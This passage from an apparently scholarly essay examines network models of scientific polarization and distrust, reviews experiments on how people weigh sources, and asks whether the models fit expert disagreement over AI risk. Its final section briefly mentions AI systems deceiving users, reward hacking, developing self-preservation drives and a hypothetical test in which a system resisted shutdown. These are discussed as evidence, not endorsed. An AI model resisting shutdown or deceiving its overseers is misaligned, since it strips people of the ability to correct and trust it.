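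Mayo-Wilson and colleagues model scientists who repeatedly choose between actions and see their neighbors' results, much as in Bala and Goyal's model. They count a method as good for an individual if someone using it alone becomes ever more certain, in the long run, to choose the best action. They count a set of methods as good for a group if the same is true of every member when they work together. They proved that meeting either standard does not guarantee meeting the other.

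One of their examples is a scientist who usually does whatever has worked best so far but sometimes tries an action at random. If she works alone, the chance of a random try in round n is 1 in n. She can expect about seven random tries in the first 1,000 rounds, and she never stops making them, so she eventually finds the best action. But she experiments less when she can see other people's results. With one colleague, the chance falls to 1 in n², and she can expect fewer than two random tries however long she works. If her colleague does the same, both may settle permanently on an inferior action.

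The opposite can happen when scientists each have a favorite theory. Each scientist usually tests whichever theory has worked best so far but occasionally returns to the favorite. A scientist who does this alone can get stuck on a bad theory, but a group finds the best one as long as every theory is somebody's favorite. This is because someone keeps testing each theory and the others learn from the results.

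The answer changes under a stricter standard, which requires a method to find the best action whatever methods others in the network use. If every member's method meets that standard, the group succeeds too, but a group can also succeed when no member's method meets it. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues therefore conclude that there are many independence theses, some true and some false.

Agreement-weighted trust does not fit neatly into any of them. An agent working alone has nobody to distrust, so it repeats whichever option has looked best so far. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues point out that this method fails even for an isolated scientist, since a run of bad luck can make her abandon the better option for good. Their theorems therefore don't show that O'Connor and Weatherall's agents are rational individuals who form a bad group.

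The trust rule also differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by doing what harms the pair. Karl gains nothing by distrusting Ian. If B works 60 percent of the time and A only 50 percent, his distrust means that one fewer of his patients recovers for every ten he treats. He would do better to believe Ian, even if everyone else remained suspicious. The group does badly because individuals like Karl do badly, which supports Davis's diagnosis.

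The other half of the thesis may be more relevant. An agent that is slightly too distrustful learns more slowly than it should, but slow learning can help the community, as it did in Zollman's ring networks. O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge that a temporary split could have this benefit, but the benefit disappears once some agents stop listening altogether.

### In what sense the agents are rational

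Weatherall and O'Connor call their agents both "highly rational actors" and "(semi) rational updaters". *Polarization and Factionization in Science* (UC Irvine, 2019), the abstract of a talk by Weatherall, calls them "semi-rational truth-seekers". The two "semi-rational" descriptions are more accurate.

The agents want the truth, and they discount good and bad news from the same source equally. A Bayesian with the right suspicions could make any single one of their updates. A doctor who had just left a hospital full of frauds might reasonably start out as suspicious as Jill.

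A scientist who doubted her colleagues' data could not reasonably keep her doubts for long if those colleagues were honest. She would notice that their results agreed with one another and with her own, and she would come to trust them more. The agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model can't learn that their colleagues are reliable in this way, because their trust depends only on how far apart their beliefs are. Their mistake is to treat disagreement as a sign of bad data without ever checking whether it is.

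## Do real people trust this way, and how far can the models be believed?

In experiments, people give less credit to those who disagree with them, even when the disagreement has nothing to do with the task. On average, though, they still listen somewhat, whereas a lasting split in O'Connor and Weatherall's model requires someone to stop listening completely.

### A skilled source with the wrong politics

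For *Epistemic spillovers* (2019), Marks, Copland and colleagues recruited Americans online and had them alternate between two tasks. In one, participants guessed whether a colored shape belonged to an invented category called "blaps", then saw another person's guess and learned who was right. In the other, they agreed or disagreed with a political statement and saw the other person's answer.

Participants could not become good at the shape task because there was no rule to learn. The four "other people" were computer programs. Two of them agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political statements and two on 20 percent. In each pair, one program gave the right answer for 80 percent of the shapes and the other for 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

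Participants then rated each source's skill with shapes. Next they classified 120 more shapes, each time choosing which of two sources to consult. They expected a bonus for doing well, so they had a reason to pick the more accurate source. If participants had no preference, each source would have received 25 percent of the choices.

| Source | Share of choices, first experiment | Share of choices, second experiment | Rated skill (0–100), first experiment | Rated skill (0–100), second experiment |
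|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and skilled | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded and guessing | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Opposed and skilled | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed and guessing | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

In both experiments, participants thought the like-minded guesser was better with shapes than the skilled opponent. Politics explained more of the variation in these ratings than skill did. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was .32 for politics and .19 for skill in the first experiment, and .22 and .07 in the second. Participants also chose to consult the guesser significantly more often than the skilled opponent in the first experiment, but the gap in the second could have been chance.

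These results support the version of the model with several questions, in which disagreement about one subject reduces trust on another. But the participants also noticed who was usually right, whereas Jill, in the earlier examples, judges Ian only by how far his beliefs are from hers.

Participants also kept learning from their political opponents. In the first experiment, when a skilled source disagreed with them about a shape, they changed their answer 62 percent of the time if the source was politically like-minded and 58 percent if it was opposed. For sources who guessed, the figures were 57 and 42 percent. Across both experiments, political disagreement reduced a source's influence by 6 to 26 percent. This reduction roughly corresponds to the model's discount and is far below the 100 percent that a permanent split requires.

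That figure calls for some caution. Participants had no opinion about blaps to defend, and they had chosen to consult the source. Marks and colleagues also continued with only the 198 of 340 people who could tell which sources were more similar to them. Politics may have a weaker effect on people who pay less attention to it.

Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Boorman and colleagues in which people evaluated financial assets and watched others do the same. Before participants knew who was right, they thought better of people who agreed with them. Once they knew, they gave others considerable credit for correct judgments that they had agreed with, but barely any for correct judgments that they had disagreed with. This is a problem for trust based on past success, which works only if people count successes fairly.

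### An unlikely claim makes its source less credible

In the simulation program Laputa, agents lose trust in a source that says something they think is unlikely. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do this too.

In one experiment, 131 people, mostly recruited through Lund University mailing lists, read about several speakers and rated each one's reliability from 0 to 10. They then learned what the speaker had claimed and rated the speaker again. For a severe cough, for example, one speaker recommended plenty of fluids in the expected version and Valium in the unexpected one. Expected claims raised the speaker's rating by an average of 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered it by an average of 1.12.

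Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Expected claims again raised the ratings, by 0.51 points. Unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.20 points, and the data were inconclusive about whether this effect was real.

In a further experiment, which made no mention of reliability, 416 people read that a speaker had made an expected or an unexpected claim, and then rated an unrelated claim by the same speaker. They found the second claim 0.64 points more convincing when the first had been expected. People therefore seem to adjust their trust in a speaker without prompting and to carry it over to unrelated claims.

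Collins and colleagues distinguish between a source that offers its own word as evidence, as when a doctor says a treatment works, and one that passes on evidence from elsewhere, as when a laboratory reports a test result. Their experiments are about sources that offer their own word. O'Connor and Weatherall's agents pass on evidence instead, and people may accept data from an opponent more easily than they accept an opinion.

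### Experts who take sides

Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) directly compared the effects of agreement and qualifications in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*. They asked 1,776 people to read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience of the subject, or a mechanical engineering degree and less experience. Some participants were told that the researcher shared their view of abortion, some that the researcher opposed that view, and some nothing about the researcher's views.

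Both agreement and expertise raised trust, but the effect of agreement was more than twice as large (.195 against .075 on a measure related to partial eta squared). Participants gave the engineer who agreed with them an average trust rating of 5.05, and the medical expert who disagreed with them 4.01. They also thought that a researcher who shared their view had spent longer studying the subject. The 208 people in a separate survey had not rated an expert's politics as especially relevant, so people may not realize how much it affects their trust, or may not like to admit it.

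This is closer to Jill's situation than the shape task is, because the disagreement is about the expert's own subject. Even here, participants still had some trust in the medical expert they disagreed with, about as much as in an engineer whose views they didn't know. But abortion is a moral question as well as a medical one, and participants rated the researcher but did not have to revise a belief based on the researcher's evidence.

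People judge a source by which way it is likely to be biased, as well as by how far its views are from their own. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, propose a Bayesian model in which a biased source always supports its own side, while an unbiased source tells the truth if it is an expert and guesses if it is not.

Suppose Anne has no idea whether a new government policy is good. She hears about it from a government supporter who she thinks has a 50 percent chance of being biased and, if he is not, an 80 percent chance of being an expert. If he praises the policy, her credence that it is good should rise from .50 to .63. If he criticizes it, her credence should fall to .10, because a biased supporter would never criticize it. On these numbers, one such criticism outweighs praise from four similar supporters.

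Young and de-Wit asked 145 British participants what someone like Anne should believe after hearing from various sources. The average answers were all within .10 of the model's predictions on a scale from 0 to 1.

O'Connor and Weatherall's rule gives an enthusiast's good and bad news the same weight, though most people would find his bad news more convincing. This tendency could make a split worse. If Karl wrongly thought Ian was biased, he might pay more attention to Ian's occasional failures than to his frequent successes and come to doubt B even more. But Ian's willingness to report failures might also persuade Karl that he was honest.

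### Does distrust push people the other way?

The claim that people anti-update is stronger and needs its own evidence. Collins and colleagues found something like anti-updating in two experiments where people rated how convincing a claim was and then learned who had made it. Learning that the source was reliable, such as a clinical nurse specialist, raised the rating by 1.84 points out of 10 in one experiment and 2.23 in the other. Learning that the source was unreliable, such as a drug addict, lowered it by 0.72 and 1.73 points.

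Collins and colleagues conclude that people sometimes treat an unreliable source's claim as evidence for the opposite. But participants may have found the claim more believable at first because they imagined an ordinary person making it, then lost that extra confidence when they learned who the speaker was. In that case, they were only ignoring the source.

In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), the climate study that O'Connor and Weatherall cite, Cook and Lewandowsky told Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming. In Australia, this increased acceptance most among supporters of free markets, who had been more doubtful. In the United States, it reduced acceptance among strong supporters of unregulated markets. Using a statistical model, they attributed the drop to active distrust of climate scientists among a small number of conservatives.

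That pattern is what anti-updating would look like, but it appeared in only one part of one country's sample. In *Consensus on consensus*, Cook and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that explaining the consensus increases acceptance of climate change, along with another study in which conservatives changed their minds the most.

Political scientists call a similar reaction the "backfire effect". In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for the same reaction on other divisive subjects. By the final version, they had tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and found no correction that backfired. They told Poynter (2016) that people across the political spectrum generally moved at least part of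 the way toward the facts.

Nyhan has since argued that researchers and journalists made too much of the original finding. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), he concludes that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, but that the improvement often fades or is outweighed by what politicians and the media say.

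Anti-updating is therefore a poor general description of how people respond to unwelcome evidence, although it may fit a few people who strongly distrust a particular source. The version of the model in which agents merely ignore those they distrust is easier to defend, but Wood and Porter's results are a problem for it too, because their participants did change their beliefs.

This evidence doesn't rule out the model, because an average can hide a minority who ignore the facts completely, and one such person is enough for a lasting split. Wood and Porter also gave people corrections from the experimenters, who may have seemed more neutral than an opponent would. The experiments best support a discount that grows with disagreement but stays below 1 for most people, which in the model produces long disagreements that eventually end.

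### Do scientists do this?

All the participants so far were members of the public. Scientists might do better, because they have training and can check one another's methods, or worse, because they have careers invested in their theories.

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views. Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) also found that graduate students in the sciences, and practicing scientists on opposite sides of a controversy, judged research to be of higher quality when it agreed with what they already believed.

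Mahoney and Koehler varied what the research found, so their experiments showed that scientists judge evidence by how well it fits their views. Neither experiment tests agreement-weighted trust, because O'Connor and Weatherall's agents judge evidence by who produced it. The two ways of judging evidence are easy to confuse in practice, because people who disagree with you tend to produce results you dislike.

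The evidence so far favors the view that scientists judge a result by how well it fits their own beliefs. This can split a community even when nobody ignores any evidence completely. To separate this rule from trusting people with similar beliefs, an experimenter could show scientists the same result and vary only what they know about the beliefs of the person who obtained it.

### What a how-possibly model can establish

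Weatherall and O'Connor describe their work on factions as "how-possibly" modeling, which explores some minimal conditions under which a phenomenon could occur. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the idea with an example from the philosophy of language. W. V. Quine argued that words could not acquire meaning by convention unless people already had a language in which to agree on the convention. Brian Skyrms then built models in which simple learners developed meaningful signals without any prior language. Because Quine had said this was impossible, the models were an answer to his argument even if no real language began that way.

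O'Connor and Weatherall's model is likewise a counterexample to the claim that a community with honest members and shared evidence must eventually agree. It would remain one even if no scientist had ever followed its trust rule. But the model cannot show that distrust caused the split among doctors over Lyme disease, since forgetting, conformity or bad faith could produce a similar one.

Rosenstock and colleagues think many network models are meant as "how-potentially" models, which point to something that might happen in real communities and deserves investigation. A result from such a model is worth pursuing if it holds under many different assumptions, or if there is good reason to think real communities meet the conditions it depends on.

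Rosenstock and colleagues applied this test to Zollman's finding that communities with fewer links reach the truth more often. Zollman had set B's success rate at .501, barely above A's .5. They tried rates up to .7 and groups of up to 100 agents, and ran each setting at least 10,000 times. With ten agents who each ran 1,000 trials per round, a ring's advantage over a complete network was under 2 percent when B's success rate was .51, and gone by .525.

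Having fewer links made large groups only slightly more accurate and much slower. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rate, agents in complete networks found the truth in 99.12 percent of runs and took an average of 20 rounds. Agents in rings always found it but took 1,977 rounds. Having fewer links helped substantially only when the group was small, had little data, and was choosing between two options that were hard to tell apart.

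Zollman had written that the ranking of the networks stayed the same under all settings, but Rosenstock and colleagues could not detect any difference between the networks under many settings. In a later model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. If they do so often enough, more links help instead of hurting, and this effect also fades when the better option is easy to identify.

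In a draft of the same paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) argued that a particular community cannot learn from such models how to organize its communication, because it can rarely know which settings describe it. In the published version, they say only that the match between the models and the world is "loose at best".

### Are the models too simple?

The philosophers Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja made a related criticism in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*. They changed several of Zollman's simplifying assumptions at once, including how scientists interact and how they choose which theory to work on. The effect of extra links then depended heavily on the circumstances. Frey and Šešelja argue that when a model is simple, modelers must test it extensively before they can say what real phenomenon it represents.

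The modelers accept much of this but defend simple models. Rosenstock and colleagues say that leaving out detail can make an explanation clearer. Zollman points out in his survey of the field that a modeler can remove confirmation bias and see what changes, which an experimenter cannot do with real people. O'Connor and Weatherall removed unequal access to information in the same way.

The results described so far do not all survive changes to the models equally well.

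| Result | Where it holds | Where it weakens or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust can split a community permanently | Straight-line, exponential and S-shaped trust curves, if trust reaches zero | Any curve on which every report keeps some effect |
| Distrust delays agreement | Discounts equal to the distance, its square or its square root | No exception among the settings tested |
| Beliefs on separate questions line up | Two or three questions, with moderate distrust | Strong distrust, which produces more than two camps |
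| Anti-updating leaves more people wrong | Most settings | A few cases, mostly in small communities |
| Fewer links make a community more accurate | Small groups with little data and similar options | Larger groups, more data or clearer differences |
| A temporary variety of opinions helps | All the models Rosenstock and colleagues discuss | If the variety becomes permanent |

Polarization also appears in Laputa, bounded confidence models and Axelrod's model, so it probably does not depend on one particular formula. But all three assume that people are influenced less by those who differ from them or say things they find unlikely, so the shared result cannot show that scientists behave this way.

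### What nobody has measured

Zollman describes two ways to test a network model. Researchers can check whether individuals behave as the agents do, which is the approach taken in the experiments on trust. They can also check whether whole groups end up where the model predicts. Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson did this for models in which people average one another's opinions. In one of their experiments, groups in a network of mostly local links made smaller errors than groups in a complete network, contrary to the prediction. To test agreement-weighted trust in a similar way, researchers could give groups a two-action problem, show members one another's beliefs and results, and count how often the groups split.

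The most important missing number is the mistrust multiplier, m, which nobody appears to have measured in any scientific community. It is also unknown whether scientists' trust falls in a straight line as disagreement grows, or whether it ever reaches zero.

In principle, researchers could measure m by working backward from an update like Jill's. If she had run Ian's trial herself, she would have moved from .30 to .68, but on his report she moved only to .45. That is 40 percent of the full change, so her discount was .60. Dividing the discount by the distance between their beliefs, .30, gives an m of 2.

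One such measurement would not be enough, because the prediction depends on how scientists treat each other's data when their credences are far apart. If m is 0.9, the community always agrees in the end, but if it is 1.1, the community can split permanently. For two scientists whose credences are .30 apart, these values give discounts of 27 and 33 percent, which an experiment could not easily tell apart. Researchers would have to study people who disagree almost completely and find out whether they ignore each other's data or give it very little weight.

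## Does the dispute over AI risk fit the models?

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to fit models of agreement-weighted trust to the dispute over AI risk, so comparing the two is an argument by analogy. The comparison also needs care because people use "the dispute over AI risk" for two disagreements. One is about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The other, between researchers in AI safety and researchers in AI ethics, is largely about which harms deserve attention first.

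### How likely is a catastrophe?

A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" usually means human extinction, humanity's permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilization, but definitions vary. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0 percent from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 50 percent from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100 percent from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy.

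*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sets out the reasoning that LeCun and Yampolskiy each gave on the Lex Fridman podcast. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves. He argues that keeping such a system safe forever would require writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he thinks there would be no chance to try again after this one.

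LeCun expects powerful AI to arrive gradually, which would leave time to fix problems. He argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. An AI that tried to manipulate people would have to get past their own AI assistants, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. Breakthroughs also spread quickly through the industry, he says, so nobody could keep a decisive lead. He and Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether it is realistic.

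### Safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the origins of the two fields. AI safety began with writers such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a superhuman AI could turn out so well or so badly that work on controlling it must start before it is built. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into five technical problems. One is "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is supervising a system whose work is too complex for people to check.

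AI ethics starts from the harm that AI systems already do, as when hiring software repeats past discrimination against women. Its researchers ask who is responsible for it, whether the people affected can understand and challenge a decision, and whose values a system serves. When a system fails, safety researchers often look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers look at the unequal society that produced the data and the system.

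Each field has a standard complaint about the other. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, many of them in marginalized groups. Safety researchers and engineers say that calls for "justice" or "inclusion" are often too vague to build into a system.

Two people could agree on every probability and still take opposite sides in the dispute over AI risk. An ethics researcher might think catastrophe fairly likely but give priority to people AI is already harming, while a safety researcher might think catastrophe unlikely but well worth preventing. So a researcher's field is a poor guide to how likely they think catastrophe is, and evidence about the split between the fields does not automatically apply to the split over that probability, or vice versa.

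### Are there really two camps?

*Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls the division between ethics and safety a false binary. The two communities overlap, and some people, such as the "accelerationists" who want AI to develop faster, belong to neither. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some people treat AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values, as a third camp, while others place it within safety or ethics.

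The same objection applies to the split over catastrophic risk. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025), some 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. Concern also extends well beyond a few famous pessimists. Field cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which roughly 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent.

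O'Connor and Weatherall's model can represent a range of views, because its agents start with many different credences and aren't divided into camps. But people in the middle make a lasting split less likely. If m were 1.5, evidence from either extreme would still have a quarter of its full effect on someone at .5, while people at the two extremes would ignore each other's evidence. So the presence of a few very confident people at each end isn't enough to show that the community has split.

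### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller looked for the divide between safety and ethics in 6,442 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or a mixture, and labeled authors by their papers. They then studied the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but lowers both separate figures. If the researchers had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one, so their preference for their own field is strong.

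However, 51 percent of the authors had a mixed record, with keywords from both fields. The three percentages match exactly if everyone in the collaborations counted was labeled either "safety" or "ethics". This suggests that the calculation either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the headline figure makes the fields look more separate than they are.

The study also found that a few prolific authors account for most of the connections between the two fields, but these authors connect the whole network, whichever field they are in. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and 88.1 percent of these chains ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. The abstract says that 5 percent of papers account for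 over 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results concern authors, not papers.

The distances between researchers also give a mixed picture.

| Pair of researchers | Share linked by five steps or fewer |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |

Links between safety and ethics researchers made up a smaller share of all links than the 21.5 percent expected if field labels were assigned at random. Even so, an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

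Co-authorship is also a poor measure of trust. People write papers with colleagues who work on the same topic, often in the same building, and they can believe the results of many people they never write with. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the fields. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, everyone sees everyone's results and the community splits anyway. If safety and ethics researchers disagree because they never come across each other's work, the model doesn't explain their disagreement.

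The study also doesn't measure the split over catastrophe. Its safety keywords include "jailbreaking", which means tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, so a paper on jailbreaking counts as safety research regardless of what its authors think about extinction. *What holds AI safety together?* covers 200 AI safety papers and finds that over 95 percent of their 1,815 authors belong to a single connected network, although the leading AI companies are fairly insular. That suggests evidence can spread easily within AI safety. But the researchers chose the papers by hand, largely from what people in the field consider essential reading, so their network can't show how well evidence reaches the skeptics.

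### Who writes about whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what papers in each field say about the other. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

| How the paper treats the other field | Number of papers |
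|---|---|
| Does not seriously engage with it | About 3,370 (95.4%) |
| Mentions its concerns alongside its own without discussing the tensions | 72 |
| Discusses the differences and builds on both fields | 59 |
| Rejects its approach | 32 |

The scores are somewhat uncertain. The language model's scores at first matched the researchers' own only moderately well. The match improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgments.

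Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the first group "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal. But their scoring can't detect a refusal. A paper on how to keep an image classifier working when its input is noisy has no reason to discuss racial injustice, yet it goes in the same group as a paper whose authors despise AI ethics. In the model, by contrast, Karl hears about a trial of the treatment he doubts and disregards the trial. Most of these papers address different questions, so what they leave out is weak evidence of distrust.

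Open rejection would be better evidence of distrust, but it was rare. Of the 32 papers that expressed it, 26 were from AI ethics. Some argued that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack, and others argued that attention to future threats hides present harm. If this reflects distrust, it is mostly on one side, whereas agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model always distrust each other equally.

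The papers that did engage with the other field seldom disputed particular claims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded whether each paper endorsed, qualified or contested the risks and remedies it discussed. About 71 percent of these judgments endorsed the risk or remedy, 26 percent qualified it, and just over 1 percent contested it. Researchers in both fields worried about poor benchmarks, opaque systems and weak regulation.

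Researchers may be more polite in academic papers than they are elsewhere. *Measuring the Machine* describes arguments on social media and at conferences that sometimes ended in personal, very public confrontations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say their collection may miss what happens on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the debate about AI safety takes place.

### Beliefs that come in packages

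Field found two sets of beliefs among AI experts, much like those of Weatherall and O'Connor's factions. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

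The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
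| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

Field's percentages imply that only about eight respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program where Field ran the survey. Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so.

Most of the questions are linked, which can explain these packages of views without distrust. A system with no goals has no reason to resist being turned off, and if people can always turn it off, catastrophe is less likely. Someone who changed their mind about whether AI systems have goals should probably reconsider the other questions too.

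The statement about AI welfare is a better test, because whether an AI can suffer has little to do with whether people can control it. If trust alone explained why these experts' beliefs were correlated, their views on welfare should have been correlated with the rest. Field reports that they were only minimally correlated, which favors logical links between the beliefs over distrust as the explanation. But the evidence is not very strong, because the few safety researchers scored about a point higher on welfare than everyone else.

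Field suggests that many skeptics are simply unfamiliar with the arguments. About 63 percent of participants had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation and resources. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Skepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, since people who find a worry implausible have little reason to study it.

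Field also gave each participant one of four texts to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions hardly changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. Distrust of the writers could explain this, but so could weak arguments or readers who had heard them before. One participant complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, an objection to the reasoning that someone could make while accepting every number in the graph.

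### Where the arguments diverge

Koçak and colleagues tried to find where exactly optimists and pessimists disagree. The 2026 revision of their paper covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into types, such as claims about the present, forecasts and causal claims. They then compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including arguments by people who had never debated each other. Of the 9,182 pairs, 7,526 reached contradictory conclusions.

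For each contradiction, they looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two people settled everything else. The last column shows what the shares would have been if people disagreed about each type of premise as often as they used it.

| Type of root disagreement | Actual share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
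| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Koçak and colleagues found that many of the disagreements rest on whether AI is something its makers design and can therefore predict, or whether its abilities and failures emerge in ways the makers cannot foresee. This is close to Field's contrast between a tool and an agent, although the two studies used very different methods.

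If each side distrusted the other's data, one might expect them to argue more about current facts, so the low share of factual disagreements counts somewhat against distrust. But the method could easily miss distrust. It records a disagreement only when both people make claims about the same point, and someone who distrusts an opponent's results may never mention them. For example, a podcast guest who thinks that AI companies exaggerate their findings might leave those findings out. The method also has no category for doubts about a source.

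### Matching the model to the dispute

The model fits the split over catastrophe better than the split between safety and ethics, because it needs a factual question that evidence could settle. A reasonable hypothesis to use is that AI systems built with current methods tend to develop aims their developers can't reliably control. The catastrophe itself can't be the hypothesis, since nobody can run trials of it.

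| In the model | In the dispute | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis that B is better | Current methods tend to produce AI systems with aims that developers can't control | Fairly well, but it leaves open how likely catastrophe is |
| Trials of B | Tests for deception, reward hacking or resistance to shutdown | Fairly well, if people agree on what a result means |
| Only agents who favor B test it | People already worried about the risk run many of the tests | Fairly well, but skeptics have evidence of their own |
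| Every agent sees every result | Researchers publish many results, but outsiders may not see a company's internal tests | Partly |
| Distance between credences | Gaps between people's views on AI's dangers | Poorly, when the probabilities are small |
| The mistrust multiplier, m | Unknown | Nobody has measured it |

Like Karl, who never tries B, a skeptic about AI risk has little reason to spend months testing whether a system will deceive its users, and so depends on reports from people who thought it might (third row). *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces how the field moved from philosophy to experiments. Work on foundations and strategy made up 67 percent of the events it records for 2005 to 2013 but only 6 percent for 2024 to 2026. The technical work is now concentrated in a few organizations, and the AI company Anthropic has the most connections.

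This concentration gives skeptics another reason for doubt. A company might exaggerate the power of its products or seek rules that hurt its competitors, and it might also play down a danger that would delay a product. People who doubt its results for these reasons are responding to its interests, which O'Connor and Weatherall's formula leaves out, rather than to how far its beliefs are from theirs.

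### Where the fit is poor

In the two-action problem, anyone who accepts the results of trials of B eventually learns how good B is. There are no such trials for AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that there is no standard method for calculating the risk, and that estimates rest on theory and judgment about events that have never occurred. Experiments can show how today's systems behave, but people would still have to decide whether more powerful ones will behave the same way. The experts could therefore stay divided even if they trusted one another completely. In the model, a lasting split among agents who see all the results is a sign of distrust, but in the dispute over AI it may only mean that the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet.

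Experts may also accept a result but disagree about what it means. Suppose an AI company reports that one of its systems resisted being shut down in a test. Ana's credence that current methods produce uncontrollable aims is .60, and she thinks such a result is three times as likely if that is true. Ben's credence is .10. He thinks the test's design strongly encouraged the system to resist, so the result was equally likely either way. Both believe the report, but Ana moves to .82 while Ben stays at .10, as he would have if he had ignored the company.

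Their credences alone can't show which of these happened. To find out, we could ask Karl and Ben whether they think the test came out as reported, and how much the result would change their minds if they were sure it had. Karl doubts the report but would become much more confident in B if he believed it. Ben believes the report and sees no reason to change his mind, so another hundred honest reports of the same test would not bring him any closer to Ana.

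Much of the evidence is public, which should limit the effect of distrust. Anyone with access to an AI system can check what it can do, and a skeptical researcher can often repeat a published experiment. Agents in the model trust their own results completely, so a skeptic who repeated the experiment would escape Karl's trap. Systems that a company has not released are harder to check. Skeptics also have to choose to look at the evidence, but unlike Karl they don't have to change sides first.

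Skeptics of AI risk can also point to evidence, such as systems that fail at simple tasks or earlier predictions about AI that turned out to be wrong. In the model, skeptics have no evidence, so they are always the mistaken camp. In the AI dispute, pessimists could miss important evidence by ignoring skeptics, and the model gives no reason to assume that the more worried camp is right.

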